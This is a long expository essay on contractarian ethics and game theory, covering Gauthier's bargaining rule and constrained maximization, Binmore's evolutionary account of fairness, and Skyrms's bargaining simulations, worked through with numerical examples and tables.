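Gauthier's rule also has an advantage that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky identified in 1975, when they proposed the same rule for two parties. Suppose Ann and Ben have a baseline of zero and can get 7.5 each, or one can get 10 and the other nothing, or they can gamble among these outcomes. Gauthier's rule and the Nash solution both give them 7.5 each. Then a new agreement becomes possible that gives Ann 10 and Ben 7. With the new gambles this allows, Ben can get at least as much as before, and usually more, for any amount that Ann gets. But the Nash solution is now the new agreement, so Ben drops from 7.5 to 7 even though his opportunities have improved. Under Gauthier's rule, they would each get about 7.7.

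Ben might well prefer a rule that never punishes him for better opportunities, but he and Ann might not arrive at it by bargaining. In the earlier case, where Ben can get at most 5, suppose Ann is holding out for 6.67 and Ben for 5. If Ann gives in, she gets 5 for certain. If she stands firm, she gets either 6.67 or, if the talks fail, nothing, so standing firm is worthwhile only while she thinks the chance of failure is below 25 per cent. Ben would get 3.33 by giving in and hopes for 5 by standing firm, so he can accept a chance of failure of up to 33 per cent. Because Ben can accept the greater risk, Ann should move towards him. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen developed this account of concessions in 1930, and Harsanyi later showed that it leads to the Nash solution.

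None of this makes 5 and 5 the fairer division. But Gauthier had offered his rule as the one rational bargainers would choose, and by 1993, as Moehler records, he had replaced it with Nash's.

### The rule returns in 2013

In "Twenty-Five On", an article in the journal *Ethics* marking the book's anniversary, Gauthier brought his rule back as "maximin proportionate gain". It selects the agreement that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, where

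proportionate gain = (outcome − baseline) / (claim − baseline)

For the same claims and baseline, a person's proportionate gain and relative concession add up to 1, so minimizing the largest relative concession is the same as maximizing the smallest proportionate gain. When Ann gets 6.67 and Ben gets 3.33, each concedes one third and gains two thirds. The 1986 book already had a version of the rule framed in terms of gains, which Lehning cites as "maximin relative benefit". Moehler is right that the later principle is the old one under a new name.

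The defence of the rule changed much more. In 1986, Gauthier had tried to show that people who each want the most for themselves would agree to it through bargaining. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings, reports that in his late essays he rejected the orthodox view of rationality as maximizing and wanted to replace it with "a theory based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation". On this view, rational people look for terms that all of them could accept, rather than asking what each could extract given what the others will do. Gauthier also applied this idea to whether people should keep their agreements.

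The new view gives Gauthier an answer to Zeuthen's argument, since people who reason this way would not use their willingness to risk a breakdown to get better terms. But it doesn't by itself lead to his rule. Nash's outcome (5 for Ann and 5 for Ben) and Gauthier's (6.67 for Ann and 3.33 for Ben) are both Pareto-optimal, as is every other division of the full ten units that gives Ben no more than 5. To choose between them, Ann and Ben also have to agree that gains should be proportional to what each person could have had. Many people would find that fair, but Ben would get 1.67 more under Nash's rule, and Pareto-optimality gives him no reason to give that up.

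## Gauthier: whether it is rational to keep the agreement

Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed how to divide the gains from working together. Ann may still do better by taking her share of the benefits and skipping her share of the work. Hobbes's Foole would see no reason for her not to do this. Hobbes replied that people who break agreements risk losing their allies. Gauthier wanted an answer that depends less on what happens after Ann cheats. He argued in *Morals by Agreement* that a rational person would become someone who keeps fair agreements, and that she then acts rationally in keeping one even when she would do better by breaking it.

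### Two kinds of maximizer

A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for herself, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximizer does her part in a fair agreement, even when cheating would pay, as long as she expects enough of the others to do theirs. She cooperates only if she expects to do at least as well as she would if everyone looked after themselves, and only if the outcome would be close to fair and Pareto-optimal. With people she expects to cheat, she behaves as a straightforward maximizer would.

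Straightforward maximizers often keep their word too. If Ann and Ben will be neighbours for years, either type may help with the harvest so that the other keeps helping, as in the repeated games that Binmore uses. The two types differ at the last harvest, when Ben has already helped and is about to move away, and nobody will hear of it if Ann stays at home. Ann will stay at home if she is a straightforward maximizer, but will still help Ben if she is a constrained one.

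The Foole considers only this final choice, but Gauthier starts with the disposition behind it, because other people respond to that disposition before Ann has done anything. Ben decides whether to help today by judging what sort of person she is. A straightforward maximizer may always choose the best option she has and still have worse options to choose from, because people who see through her do not offer to cooperate. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because people who have it do best in dealings with one another. Second, once someone has acquired it, it is rational to act on it.

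### When constraint pays

In his earliest version, Gauthier assumed that people could plainly see one another's dispositions. After Derek Parfit pointed this out, Gauthier replaced the assumption with *translucency*, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell whether someone is a constrained maximizer.

Gauthier's model scales payoffs from 0 to 1. Cheating a cooperator yields 1, mutual cooperation yields u'', mutual defection yields u', and cooperating with a cheat yields 0. People meet in random pairs, and a share r of them are constrained maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, p is the chance that they recognize each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, q is the chance that she mistakes him for a constrained maximizer and he cheats her. In all other cases, both defect.

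Everyone would get u' if nobody ever cooperated. A constrained maximizer improves on this by u'' − u' when she recognizes another of her kind, which happens with probability rp. She loses u' when a cheat fools her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Her expected payoff is therefore

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u' whenever he fools a constrained one, so he can expect

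u' + rq(1 − u')

If we subtract u' from both and divide by rq(u'' − u'), we find that constraint pays better when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]

The term (1 − u')/(u'' − u') is the ratio of the gain from cheating to the gain from cooperating. The rest of the right-hand side represents what constrained maximizers lose to cheats, and is zero when there are no cheats.

Suppose u' is 1/3, u'' is 2/3, and half the population is constrained. The threshold is then 2 + 1 = 3, so constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely to recognize one another as to fall for a cheat. If p is 60 per cent, the expected payoffs are:

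| Chance of falling for a cheat (q) | p/q | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.383 | 0.433 |

The threshold falls to about 2.1 if nine people in ten are constrained, and rises to 11 if only one in ten is. It never falls to 1, because cheating a cooperator always yields more than cooperating with her. So constraint would never be the better strategy if constrained maximizers trusted cheats as often as they trusted one another. If they never trusted a cheat, constraint would be better wherever they could find one another. Parties able to inspect each other's workings, as some AI systems might be, could come close to never trusting a cheat.

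With p/q at 6, constraint is rational only if more than one person in five is already constrained. Dawkins's Grudgers likewise do well among Cheats only when there are enough Grudgers. Gauthier's condition can therefore explain why people should stay trustworthy when enough others are, but not why it would be rational for the first few to become so.

The calculation also treats everyone else's disposition as fixed while one person chooses hers. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on her choice. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's result applies to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Two rational actors choosing their dispositions in response to each other would both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. Part of the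 reason, as the one-in-five figure suggests, is that each person does best to be straightforward if she expects everyone else to be.

Franssen also allows for one constrained maximizer exploiting another by accident, which can happen if Ann recognizes Ben but he doesn't recognize her. With the payoffs above, this helps Gauthier, because the two get 1 and 0, an average of 1/2, when mutual defection would have given them 1/3 each.

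### Does a useful disposition make the act rational?

The Foole can agree that Ann was wise to become a constrained maximizer. He can still say that this disposition leads her to make a mistake when she helps Ben at the last harvest.

Sobel rejects the principle that a disposition is rational whenever having it is advantageous, and he gives a parallel case about desire. Suppose a man is sure that only people who do not want wealth get it. Wanting wealth works against him, but even after long reflection he may still want it for what it makes possible. Sobel concludes that whether a desire is rational and whether it is worth cultivating are separate questions. A critic of Gauthier can draw the same distinction about Ann's disposition to keep her word.

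Threats make the problem worse. A reputation for carrying out threats can be very useful, so Gauthier's principle seemed to commit people to carrying out a failed threat even when doing so would ruin them. In 1994 he adopted a stricter test, under which it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. Ann's promise to Ben passes the test, because after he has helped her and she has helped him, she is 2 better off than if she had promised nothing. Her threat to burn his hut fails, because if he refuses to give way, burning it leaves her 1 worse off than if she had never threatened him. The test therefore separates promises from threats without a moral premise. This helps a contractarian who wants to keep threats from shaping the terms of a bargain, although the test restrains only people who already deliberate in Gauthier's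 way.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows what is still in dispute. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon, the money is either in your account or not, and drinking cannot change that. Drinking passes Gauthier's test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The Foole would not drink. Gauthier can reply that someone who knows she will reason like the Foole in the afternoon cannot form the intention at midnight, so she never gets the million.

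This reply shows that the Foole's way of deliberating leaves him worse off, even by his own standards. It doesn't show that he would benefit from drinking once the money has arrived. The reply may be enough to explain why there are trustworthy people, since people firmly disposed to keep their word won't stop to reason as the Foole does. It is less useful to someone who is wondering, on the morning of Ben's harvest, whether to go.

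The argument also requires that people can change how they make decisions. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, notes that someone could get nearly the same effect by changing her preferences so that deliberately breaking an agreement was the worst outcome for her. Ann would then help because she wanted to, and the Foole would have nothing to object to. Mackie had relied on roughly this kind of conscience. *Morals by Convention*, a doctoral thesis, criticizes Gauthier for never explaining how people internalize the constrained disposition. It proposes that repeated dealings give rise to conventions, which support cooperative behaviour and let people know one another's dispositions. This is more realistic, but it relies on the kind of continuing social pressure that Gauthier had hoped not to need.

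### Cheats who look honest

The most profitable disposition might be to seem constrained and cheat when it is safe. Better mimicry raises q, and in the table above, a rise from 10 to 30 per cent makes cheating the better policy. Gauthier replied that constrained maximizers have reason to get better at spotting cheats. But cheats have just as much reason to improve their disguise, and the theory of rational choice doesn't settle whether detection or disguise will improve faster. The model also leaves out the time and effort it takes to investigate people.

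A person who is almost constrained would be harder to detect than a thorough cheat. Suppose Ann keeps her word about harvests, debts and borrowed tools, and is sincerely ashamed at the thought of breaking it, but would break it once to seize a kingdom. Her neighbours have years of evidence that she is honest and perhaps none of the exception. She therefore gets nearly all the benefits of constraint and can still seize the kingdom if the chance comes. Translucency gives people a good reason to be reliable in everyday dealings, where others have many chances to learn what they are like, but a much weaker reason to refuse the Foole's rare and enormous prize.

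Gauthier's own definition is similarly vague. A constrained maximizer cooperates when she expects an outcome that is *nearly* fair and optimal, but Gauthier gives no figure for how near it must be. Two constrained maximizers could therefore disagree about whether to cooperate in a given arrangement.

People also can't always exclude the cheats they do recognize. If only six of the ten people in Hardin's public-good example pay their $5, each payer gains $1 and each of the other four gains $6. Ann cannot make her $5 benefit only the honest people. Gauthier thought that arrangements that failed to exclude straightforward maximizers would break down, leaving no benefits to share. Sobel answers with a three-person dilemma in which one person defects and the other two get 3 each by cooperating anyway. If either of them defected, the other would follow, and both would get only 2. These two gain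 from constraint even though the defector benefits too, but the defector has no reason here to reform.

### Choosing an outcome together

By 2013 Gauthier no longer thought of cooperation as a constraint on maximizing. *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (Gauthier 2013) starts with two similar interactions, but maximizers reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in only one of them. He argues that where the invisible hand fails, a social contract provides an outcome for rational people to aim at together. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he found it implausible that people could interact in a fully rational way and yet "leave on the table benefits" that some could have enjoyed at no cost to others. *Reason and Pareto‐Optimization* (Browne 2017) describes the view as holding that rational action should *sometimes* aim at Pareto-optimality. The qualification matters because Gauthier still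 expected people to cooperate only with those they think will do the same, so they still need to be able to tell who those people are.

Sugden (2016), in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, compares constrained maximization with Gauthier's 1975 account of coordination. In a game called Hi-Lo, two people who cannot communicate each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. High is obviously right, but the rule of making your best reply to the other player only implies that you should match their choice. The economist Thomas Schelling had explained coordination by focal points, options that stand out to everyone, such as a famous landmark where two people might look for each other in a strange city. Schelling and D. H. Hodgson thought that success in such games required a departure from ordinary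 individual rationality, but Gauthier denied this in 1975.

Two constrained maximizers who recognize each other are in a position rather like Hi-Lo. Each will cooperate if the other will, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. If they ask what they should do *together*, the answer is to cooperate, which is as obvious as choosing High in Hi-Lo. Finding the outcome that stands out is enough in Hi-Lo, because once Ann expects Ben to choose High, High is also best for her. It solves only part of the problem in a prisoner's dilemma, where she does best by defecting even if she expects him to cooperate.

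Pareto-optimality does not solve the rest of the problem either. In the card game from the first section, the outcome where Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 0 is also Pareto-optimal, since neither could get more without the other getting less. Gauthier can rule it out only by adding that Ann should aim at something Ben could also accept, which the Foole disputes.

In the late essays that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses, Gauthier defends this by comparing morality with friendship. Someone who visits a sick friend only for what he can get out of it is not really a friend, so he misses what is good about friendship. Similarly, only people who treat a promise as a reason in itself get the benefits of a moral life. Personal benefit becomes one of several sources of reasons, and people can use each to criticize the others. This describes trustworthy people better than the earlier theory did.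 But the only argument available for persuading someone who does not yet treat promises as reasons is that she would be better off if she did, which was already Gauthier's argument in 1986.

### Contracts that nobody signed

So far Ann has been keeping promises she actually made. Gauthier also wants people to follow the terms of an imagined bargain among equally rational people who respected the Lockean proviso. On this reading, a constrained maximizer also keeps agreements that she never made but would have made.

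Suppose Ann and Ben would have agreed in spring, before anyone knew where hail would fall, to share any losses, but they never discussed it. In August, hail ruins Ben's field. Ann has a prudential reason to pay if her neighbours look for people who honour agreements they would have made, and will treat her accordingly. That reason comes from the neighbours' actual expectations, so if they expect her to keep only the promises she made, the imagined agreement gives her no prudential reason to pay.

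It is also unclear which imagined agreement she should consult. She would have signed one contract if she had not known which field was hers, another if she had known that hers was sheltered, and a third if Ben had been threatening her with violence. In "Twenty-Five On", Gauthier answers that people cannot hold the bargaining session he describes, but that following its results brings society "as close as is possible to the status of a voluntary association". Many people would find that attractive, but it will not persuade a straightforward maximizer who does not want to live in a voluntary association.

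### Narrow and broad compliance

Gauthier argued that people should hold out for fair terms. He called someone *broadly compliant* if she will cooperate on any terms that leave her better off than if nobody cooperated, and *narrowly compliant* if she insists on at least a fair share. If most people were broadly compliant, others could profit by demanding most of the gains, leaving the compliant with very little. But greedy people find no partners if everyone is narrowly compliant, so nobody has a reason to become greedy.

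Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that broadly compliant people can enjoy this protection for nothing. Narrowly compliant people deter greed by turning down unfair deals that would still have benefited them. Someone who accepts such deals gets the extra benefit, and her one decision hardly affects how many greedy people there are. Koons illustrates the objection with a three-person game and then proposes a repair. These are one person's payoffs, depending on what the other two are like:

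| The other two | If she is narrow | If she is broad | If she is broad, after Koons's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One greedy, one narrow | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Both narrow | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Without the repair, broad compliance is never worse than narrow compliance, and it is better whenever someone greedy is around. People would therefore drift towards broad compliance, and greed would then become advantageous.

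To fix this, Koons proposes that narrowly compliant people refuse to deal with broadly compliant people as well as greedy ones. The payoff to a person who becomes broadly compliant among narrowly compliant neighbours then drops from 5 to 0. The philosopher Peter Danielson had proposed something similar, but his cooperators would still deal with people who demand fair terms for themselves and don't care whom else their partners deal with. Koons points out that those people would be free riders too, benefiting from the shunning without doing any. His cooperators therefore deal only on fair terms and only with others who have the same disposition.

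If enough people adopt the repaired disposition, everyone has reason to keep it. But Ann would now have to judge whether Ben will cheat, whether he accepts unfair terms from third parties, and whether he shuns those who do. If people are only translucent, she will often get this wrong and turn away partners who would have treated her fairly. Koons's game also has stable outcomes in which two greedy people exploit one who is broadly compliant. The exploited person cannot escape by becoming narrowly compliant on her own, because she would then get 0 instead of 1.

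Koons adds that there are infinitely many dispositions of this kind, one for each conception of fairness, and uses this to argue against Gauthier's defence of the Lockean baseline. If everyone around Ann insists on terms that start from Buchanan's natural distribution, she gains nothing by insisting on the proviso alone among them. She does best by adopting whatever standard of fairness the others already use.

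## Binmore: fairness as a way of choosing among stable arrangements

If Ann does best by adopting whatever standard of fairness her neighbours already use, we need to know where their standard came from. Ken Binmore thinks people acquired a sense of fairness, first through biological evolution and then through cultural evolution, because it helped them choose among ways of living together. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) presents his theory as an attempt to follow Mackie's advice that moral philosophers study anthropology and game theory. He claims no moral authority for the reforms he favours, and in *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore 2007) he adds that nobody else has such authority either.

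Binmore uses "social contract" to mean the shared understandings that let people in a society coordinate what they do. Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, reports that Binmore thinks a good social contract should be stable (an equilibrium), efficient (Pareto-optimal) and fair. Stability matters even to people who care only about fairness, because an arrangement that gives its members reason to cheat will not last.

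### Cooperation without an enforcer

Gauthier wanted to show that rational people could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Binmore thinks they can't, and he finds this no more paradoxical than a strong swimmer drowning with his feet in concrete. He also thinks the one-off game is a poor model of human life, because our ancestors lived in small groups and dealt with the same people every day.

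Suppose Ann and Ben play the card game from the first section over and over. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value now of a point in the next round. It is below 1 if they are impatient or if the game might end before then. Each cooperates until the other defects, and after that defects for ever. Ann can then expect:

- if she keeps cooperating, 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- if she defects now, 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

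The first total is at least as large as the second whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

| Discount factor | Ann keeps cooperating | Ann defects now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The threat is believable because mutual defection is an equilibrium, so patient players can cooperate without Hobbes's sovereign. Binmore adds that enforcement by a sovereign would still be part of the game, since police officers and judges are also players and need their own reasons to do their jobs.

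Permanent retaliation does occur. Diamond traders in Antwerp pass stones to one another without written contracts, and they shut out anyone they suspect of cheating. Among friends and relatives, punishment is usually much milder, such as a slightly cooler greeting, since anyone could be the next offender. Foragers first laugh at an offender, then stop talking to him, and expel him only if he persists.

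### Too many ways to cooperate

In the early 1950s, several game theorists independently proved what became known as the folk theorem. If the players in a repeated game are patient enough and can see what the others do, any outcome that gives each player more than her minimax payoff, on average, can be an equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the most she can get when the others do their worst to her.

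In the card game, the minimax payoff is 1. Ann and Ben can therefore sustain cooperation at 3 each, but they can also sustain much less equal arrangements. Suppose Ben always cooperates, while Ann cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Ann then averages 4 and Ben 1.5. If Ben defects, he gets 1 in every later round, so he accepts the arrangement as long as δ is above about 0.84. The arrangement is also efficient, so a contract can be stable and efficient while one party exploits the other.

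The folk theorem also doesn't explain how cooperation began. In *Evolution and the social contract*, Skyrms (2007) models a population in which some people always defect and others play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying their partner's last move. He finds two stable states, much like those of Dawkins's Grudgers and Cheats. With his payoffs and a 60 per cent chance of another round, a population that starts evenly split ends up defecting.

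### The game of life and the game of morals

Binmore calls everything people do that affects one another the "game of life". Its rules come from physics, biology and the available technology, so nobody can break them. Laws, which people can break, are only part of how a society plays the game. A workable social contract has to be an equilibrium of this game, and the folk theorem implies that the game has a great many equilibria to choose from.

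A group with a leader can let the leader choose, but Binmore's foragers had no leaders. He thinks they chose by playing a second, make-believe game, the "game of morals". Its rules allow anyone to appeal to the original position, Rawls's imaginary situation in which people choose an arrangement without knowing which of them they will turn out to be. Ann and Ben ask which equilibrium they would have agreed on there, and then play it. Nothing forces them to follow these rules, but if each expects the other to play the equilibrium the rules pick out, neither gains by doing anything else.

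Binmore has in mind small problems, such as who goes through a door first or how much to take of a popular dish. As Ślepowroński explains in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, the claim is that people quickly and without reflection settle on the result they would have reached if they had negotiated behind an imaginary veil.

### From sharing food to imagining being someone else

This seems a strange thing for evolution to have produced, but Binmore traces it to food sharing. A vampire bat that goes about sixty hours without feeding is likely to die, and a hungry bat will beg blood from another in its roost. Bats feed even unrelated neighbours, and are more willing to feed those that have fed them before, so in effect they insure one another against hunger.

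Two foragers could do the same. In the morning, neither Ann nor Ben knows who will find food that day, so each has a selfish reason to favour a rule that looks after whoever finds none. Ann really might be the unlucky one, whereas in the original position she has to pretend that she might be Ben. Binmore thinks this step is smaller than it looks, because Ann already weighs the interests of a hungry future self against those of a well-fed one and gives some weight to her relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a principle in biology, she should value a full cousin's reproductive success at one eighth of her own. Binmore suggests that people began to treat outsiders as honorary relatives, sometimes by mistake, and kept doing so where the result happened to be stable.

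His main evidence is that foragers as far apart as the Kalahari and Greenland shared food, especially meat, very equally and tolerated no bosses. In his account, they hoarded food when they could get away with it, and shared mostly because the others would punish them if they didn't.

Ślepowroński gives reasons for caution. Most of these groups eat their food within days of getting it and live in harsh places where a failed experiment with the rules could mean starvation. These shared circumstances might have led them to similar rules without any inherited device. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm also found that foragers have to work constantly to keep would-be leaders from dominating, which suggests dominance comes at least as naturally to people as equality.

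### Empathetic preferences

In the original position, Ann has to compare being herself in one situation with being Ben in another. Binmore calls such a ranking an empathetic preference. His example is someone who would rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple. This person knows that Eve is modest and that Adam likes apples but doesn't mind being naked, and judges each situation by the tastes of the person in it. This does not require sympathy, so a con artist may be very good at it.

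The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a person's empathetic preferences amount to a rate of exchange between one person's units of utility and another's, which Nash's method did not provide. Binmore expresses this rate by giving each person a weight, which he calls a social index. He thinks we pick up these weights by unconsciously imitating people we admire, so they vary between cultures and from one situation to another. He compares the original position to a deep grammar that all humans share, and the weights to the differences between languages such as French and Japanese.

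### Why fair shares are proportional

In one of Binmore's examples, which Ślepowroński reproduces, two people want to meet and can choose among ten places. If they fail to meet, Ann gets 4 and Ben gets 2. The table shows how much more each gets by meeting at each of the three places that matter here.

| Place | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 576 |
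| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 600 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 576 |

Suppose their culture gives them equal weights. Someone with an even chance of being Ann or Ben could expect to gain 26 at place 8, 25 at place 7 and 24 at place 6. If an outside power could hold people to what they agreed behind the veil, they would choose place 8, which has the largest sum. This is how Harsanyi arrived at utilitarianism.

The game of morals has no outside power. At place 8, whoever turns out to be Ben gains 16 and can see that he would have gained 36 as Ann, so he will want to try again. Sugden, in a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, notes that Binmore allows this. Any party who dislikes the result can demand a re-run. An agreement can survive that only if being Ann and being Ben are equally good by the standard they share. With equal weights, they therefore meet at place 6. With weights w₁ for Ann and w₂ for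 Ben, the condition is

Ann's gain / w₁ = Ben's gain / w₂

The proportional solution is the best agreement for both of them that meets this condition. Binmore calls it egalitarian, although it gives equal gains only when the weights are equal. He points out that some psychologists had already found the same formula in how people judge exchanges, which they consider fair when each person's gain is in proportion to their perceived worth.

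### How the weights come to follow power

If Ann and Ben bargained openly, with no thought of fairness, they would agree on place 7, the Nash bargaining solution. At place 6, Ben gains 4 more than he would at place 7, and Ann gains 6 less. Binmore doesn't expect Ben's advantage to last, because people copy those who do well, including their ideas about who deserves what. He argues that in a stable environment the weights will shift until the fair outcome matches the Nash outcome.

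Here they would settle at 3 for Ann and 2 for Ben, because 30/3 = 20/2. Ann and Ben would still appeal to the original position and sincerely call place 7 fair, but they would get exactly what they would have got by bargaining without any morality.

A fairness norm can still affect the outcome for a while after circumstances change. Suppose Ann and Ben have long had equal weights and split six fish equally, and then each fish becomes twice as useful to Ann. The Nash solution remains three fish each, because doubling one person's gains doesn't affect it. But under the old weights Ann and Ben should gain equally, so Ann should now take two fish and Ben four. Once the weights have drifted to 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben, the fair split is three each again.

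### What this means for the weak

Binmore says that fairness norms help people settle on one of the many ways of balancing power, and that they did not evolve as a substitute for it. Power enters his theory through the weights, which come to reflect it, and through the formula, which counts only gains over the status quo, so Ann keeps the advantage of anything she has already taken from Ben. Ślepowroński observes that Rawls designed the original position to keep status out of decisions about justice, and that Binmore's version allows status to affect them.

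Binmore is less clear about how rank affects fair shares. He remarks that a poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner would have been in trouble for taking too large a helping. Yet he predicts in his lecture that people will always think it fair for someone of high status to get a *smaller* share. It is hard to see how both claims could follow from the same theory.

The weak have some protection, because they can refuse to go along if they get too little. But Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, points out that slaves cannot walk away from the social contract, and suggests this is why slave societies could be so unequal. Binmore thinks that campaigning against slavery in Aristotle's time would have achieved nothing, and that reformers should first work out which other contracts are feasible. Widerquist objects that if morality is just whatever the prevailing contract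 requires, a slave who tries to escape is acting immorally, even though she never accepted the contract and gets nothing from it. Like those who would prune Mackie's moral concepts, Binmore can only reply that he would prefer different rules.

### Dividing a cake by imitation

Sugden doubts that fairness has much to do with the original position. At a busy crossroads, drivers let whoever arrived first go first. They do so because they expect others to, and they resent anyone who pushes in. Nobody has to imagine being the other driver. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many places.

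The philosopher Brian Skyrms has used simple models to study how far imitation alone could spread equal division. People in a large population meet at random in pairs, and each demands a share of a cake. If the two demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both people get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. Demands that do better than average become more common.

Suppose the only possible demands are a third, a half and two thirds. A population where everyone demands half is stable. So is one where half the people are modest and demand a third, while the other half are greedy and demand two thirds. Modest people always get their third. Greedy people get two thirds half the time and nothing otherwise, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest people and averages a quarter, so the habit dies out. Everyone in this population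 is worse off, on average, than if they all demanded half.

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran a version with ten dimes from 100,000 random starting points:

| Demands that survive | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 5 only | 62,209 |
| 4 and 6 | 27,469 |
| 3 and 7 | 8,801 |
| 2 and 8 | 1,483 |
| 1 and 9 | 38 |

Equal division won about 62 per cent of the time, which Alexander and Skyrms thought was too little to explain why the norm is so common. The result changes if people tend to meet others like themselves. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, returns to the three demands and adds a correlation of 1/5. In effect, one meeting in five is with someone of your own type, and the rest are random. Greedy people now run into one another more often and get nothing. The mixture of modest and greedy people balances when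 five eighths are modest, and both types again average a third. But a newcomer who demands half averages

(1/5 × 1/2) + (4/5 × 5/8 × 1/2) = 0.35

This is slightly more than a third, so demanding half spreads. With this much correlation, equal division takes over whatever the starting mixture of the three demands. Any correlation above 1/6 would give demanding half an advantage over the other two demands.

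Living among the same neighbours has a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 simulated people on a grid, where each bargained with the eight around them and then copied the most successful. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about sixteen generations on average. When everyone got new random neighbours each generation, the figure fell to around 70 per cent, so most of the effect came from fixed neighbours. People inside a patch of equal dividers get five dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40 in all. Someone at the edge of the patch who demands six can get at most 30, so the people around them copy the equal dividers.

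Skyrms warns that correlation can also work against equality. If people can see which group others belong to, one group may end up always demanding two thirds when dealing with the other, which always settles for one third.

These models show that equal division can spread without anyone imagining an original position. But the two people in them are equally strong and would each get nothing without a deal, so equal division is the obvious convention. We learn less from them about what people with unequal alternatives would come to think fair, which Binmore's theory is meant to predict.

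### Gintis on cheating and reciprocity

The economist Herbert Gintis doubts that the folk theorem can explain human cooperation. According to Seabright, Gintis argues that cooperation can break down dramatically if retaliation is even slightly unreliable, for example because people sometimes misjudge what others have done. The problem is worse in large groups. Suppose each person's honest contribution has a 1 per cent chance of looking like cheating, and one such mistake ends cooperation. Two people face about a 2 per cent risk of this in each round, but a group of fifty faces about 40 per cent. More forgiving punishments would reduce the damage but also deter less cheating.

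Gintis also argues that watching and punishing people is a burden. Binmore (2006) replies in *Why do people cooperate?* that it is almost no burden in a small community. When he lived in a village, his neighbours enjoyed keeping track of him and his odd visitors. People who fail to punish offenders also risk disapproval. This is a good answer for villages and foraging bands, where Binmore thinks fairness evolved, but not for a city.

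Gintis's own explanation is strong reciprocity, a built-in liking people have for returning kindness and punishing cheats even when they gain nothing by it. Its supporters cite experiments in which people contribute to a common fund, or spend money to punish those who don't. Binmore thinks people bring habits into the laboratory from the repeated games of ordinary life. The Orma, an East African people, contributed generously in one such experiment, which they recognized as *harambee*, the village collections for things like schools, in which neighbours make sure everyone pays. In Western experiments with no punishment, about 90 per cent of people contribute nothing once they have had some practice.

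Binmore also argues that a few reciprocators can make selfish people cooperate. In his model of a labour market, employers and anonymous workers meet for a fixed number of rounds. A low wage gives both sides 0.1. A high wage gives both 0.9 if the worker makes an effort, but if the worker shirks, the employer gets 0 and the worker gets 1. If one player in eight reciprocates until they see someone cheat, an employer who pays a high wage can expect 0.9/8, or about 0.11, even in the last round, when every selfish worker shirks. That is slightly more than the 0.1 from a low wage. In earlier rounds, selfish workers make an effort too, because shirking would turn the reciprocators against high wages.

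Seabright uses the same kind of reasoning to argue *for* including reciprocity in the theory. If a few reciprocators can change how everyone behaves, an account of cooperation that leaves them out misses something important. He also distinguishes two ways of designing institutions with Hume's knaves in mind. Courts and police forces can withstand some judges and officers who care only about themselves, but they would collapse if all of them did. A corrupt policeman has to worry that he may come before an honest judge.

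Binmore repeats an objection from the philosopher Don Ross, who defends him in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*. Ross thinks strong reciprocity would have had to appear in one improbably large evolutionary step. But Binmore concedes that ordinary reciprocity, in which people return favours because it benefits them, could have been an intermediate step. The remaining disagreement is largely about how strong and how common the feelings behind strong reciprocity are.

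### Why would a sense of justice evolve?

Seabright's main objection is a dilemma about the foragers. If they could watch one another closely enough to keep selfish people honest, they were together often enough to bargain over the terms. Anyone who set aside her own advantages and asked what was fair would then have done worse than someone who pressed them, so a sense of justice should have died out. If they could not watch one another that closely, a sense of justice might have helped them coordinate, but selfish people would have cheated whenever they were alone, for instance by hiding some of the honey they found in the forest.

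Seabright accepts that the foragers often couldn't watch one another, and concludes that they must not have been purely selfish. He thinks people disposed to reciprocate did well because others could recognize them, perhaps by signals hard to fake, such as laughter. A rule like "you fed me when I was hungry, so I will feed you when you are" already requires someone to imagine another person's circumstances. He thinks a theory of justice could have grown out of that.

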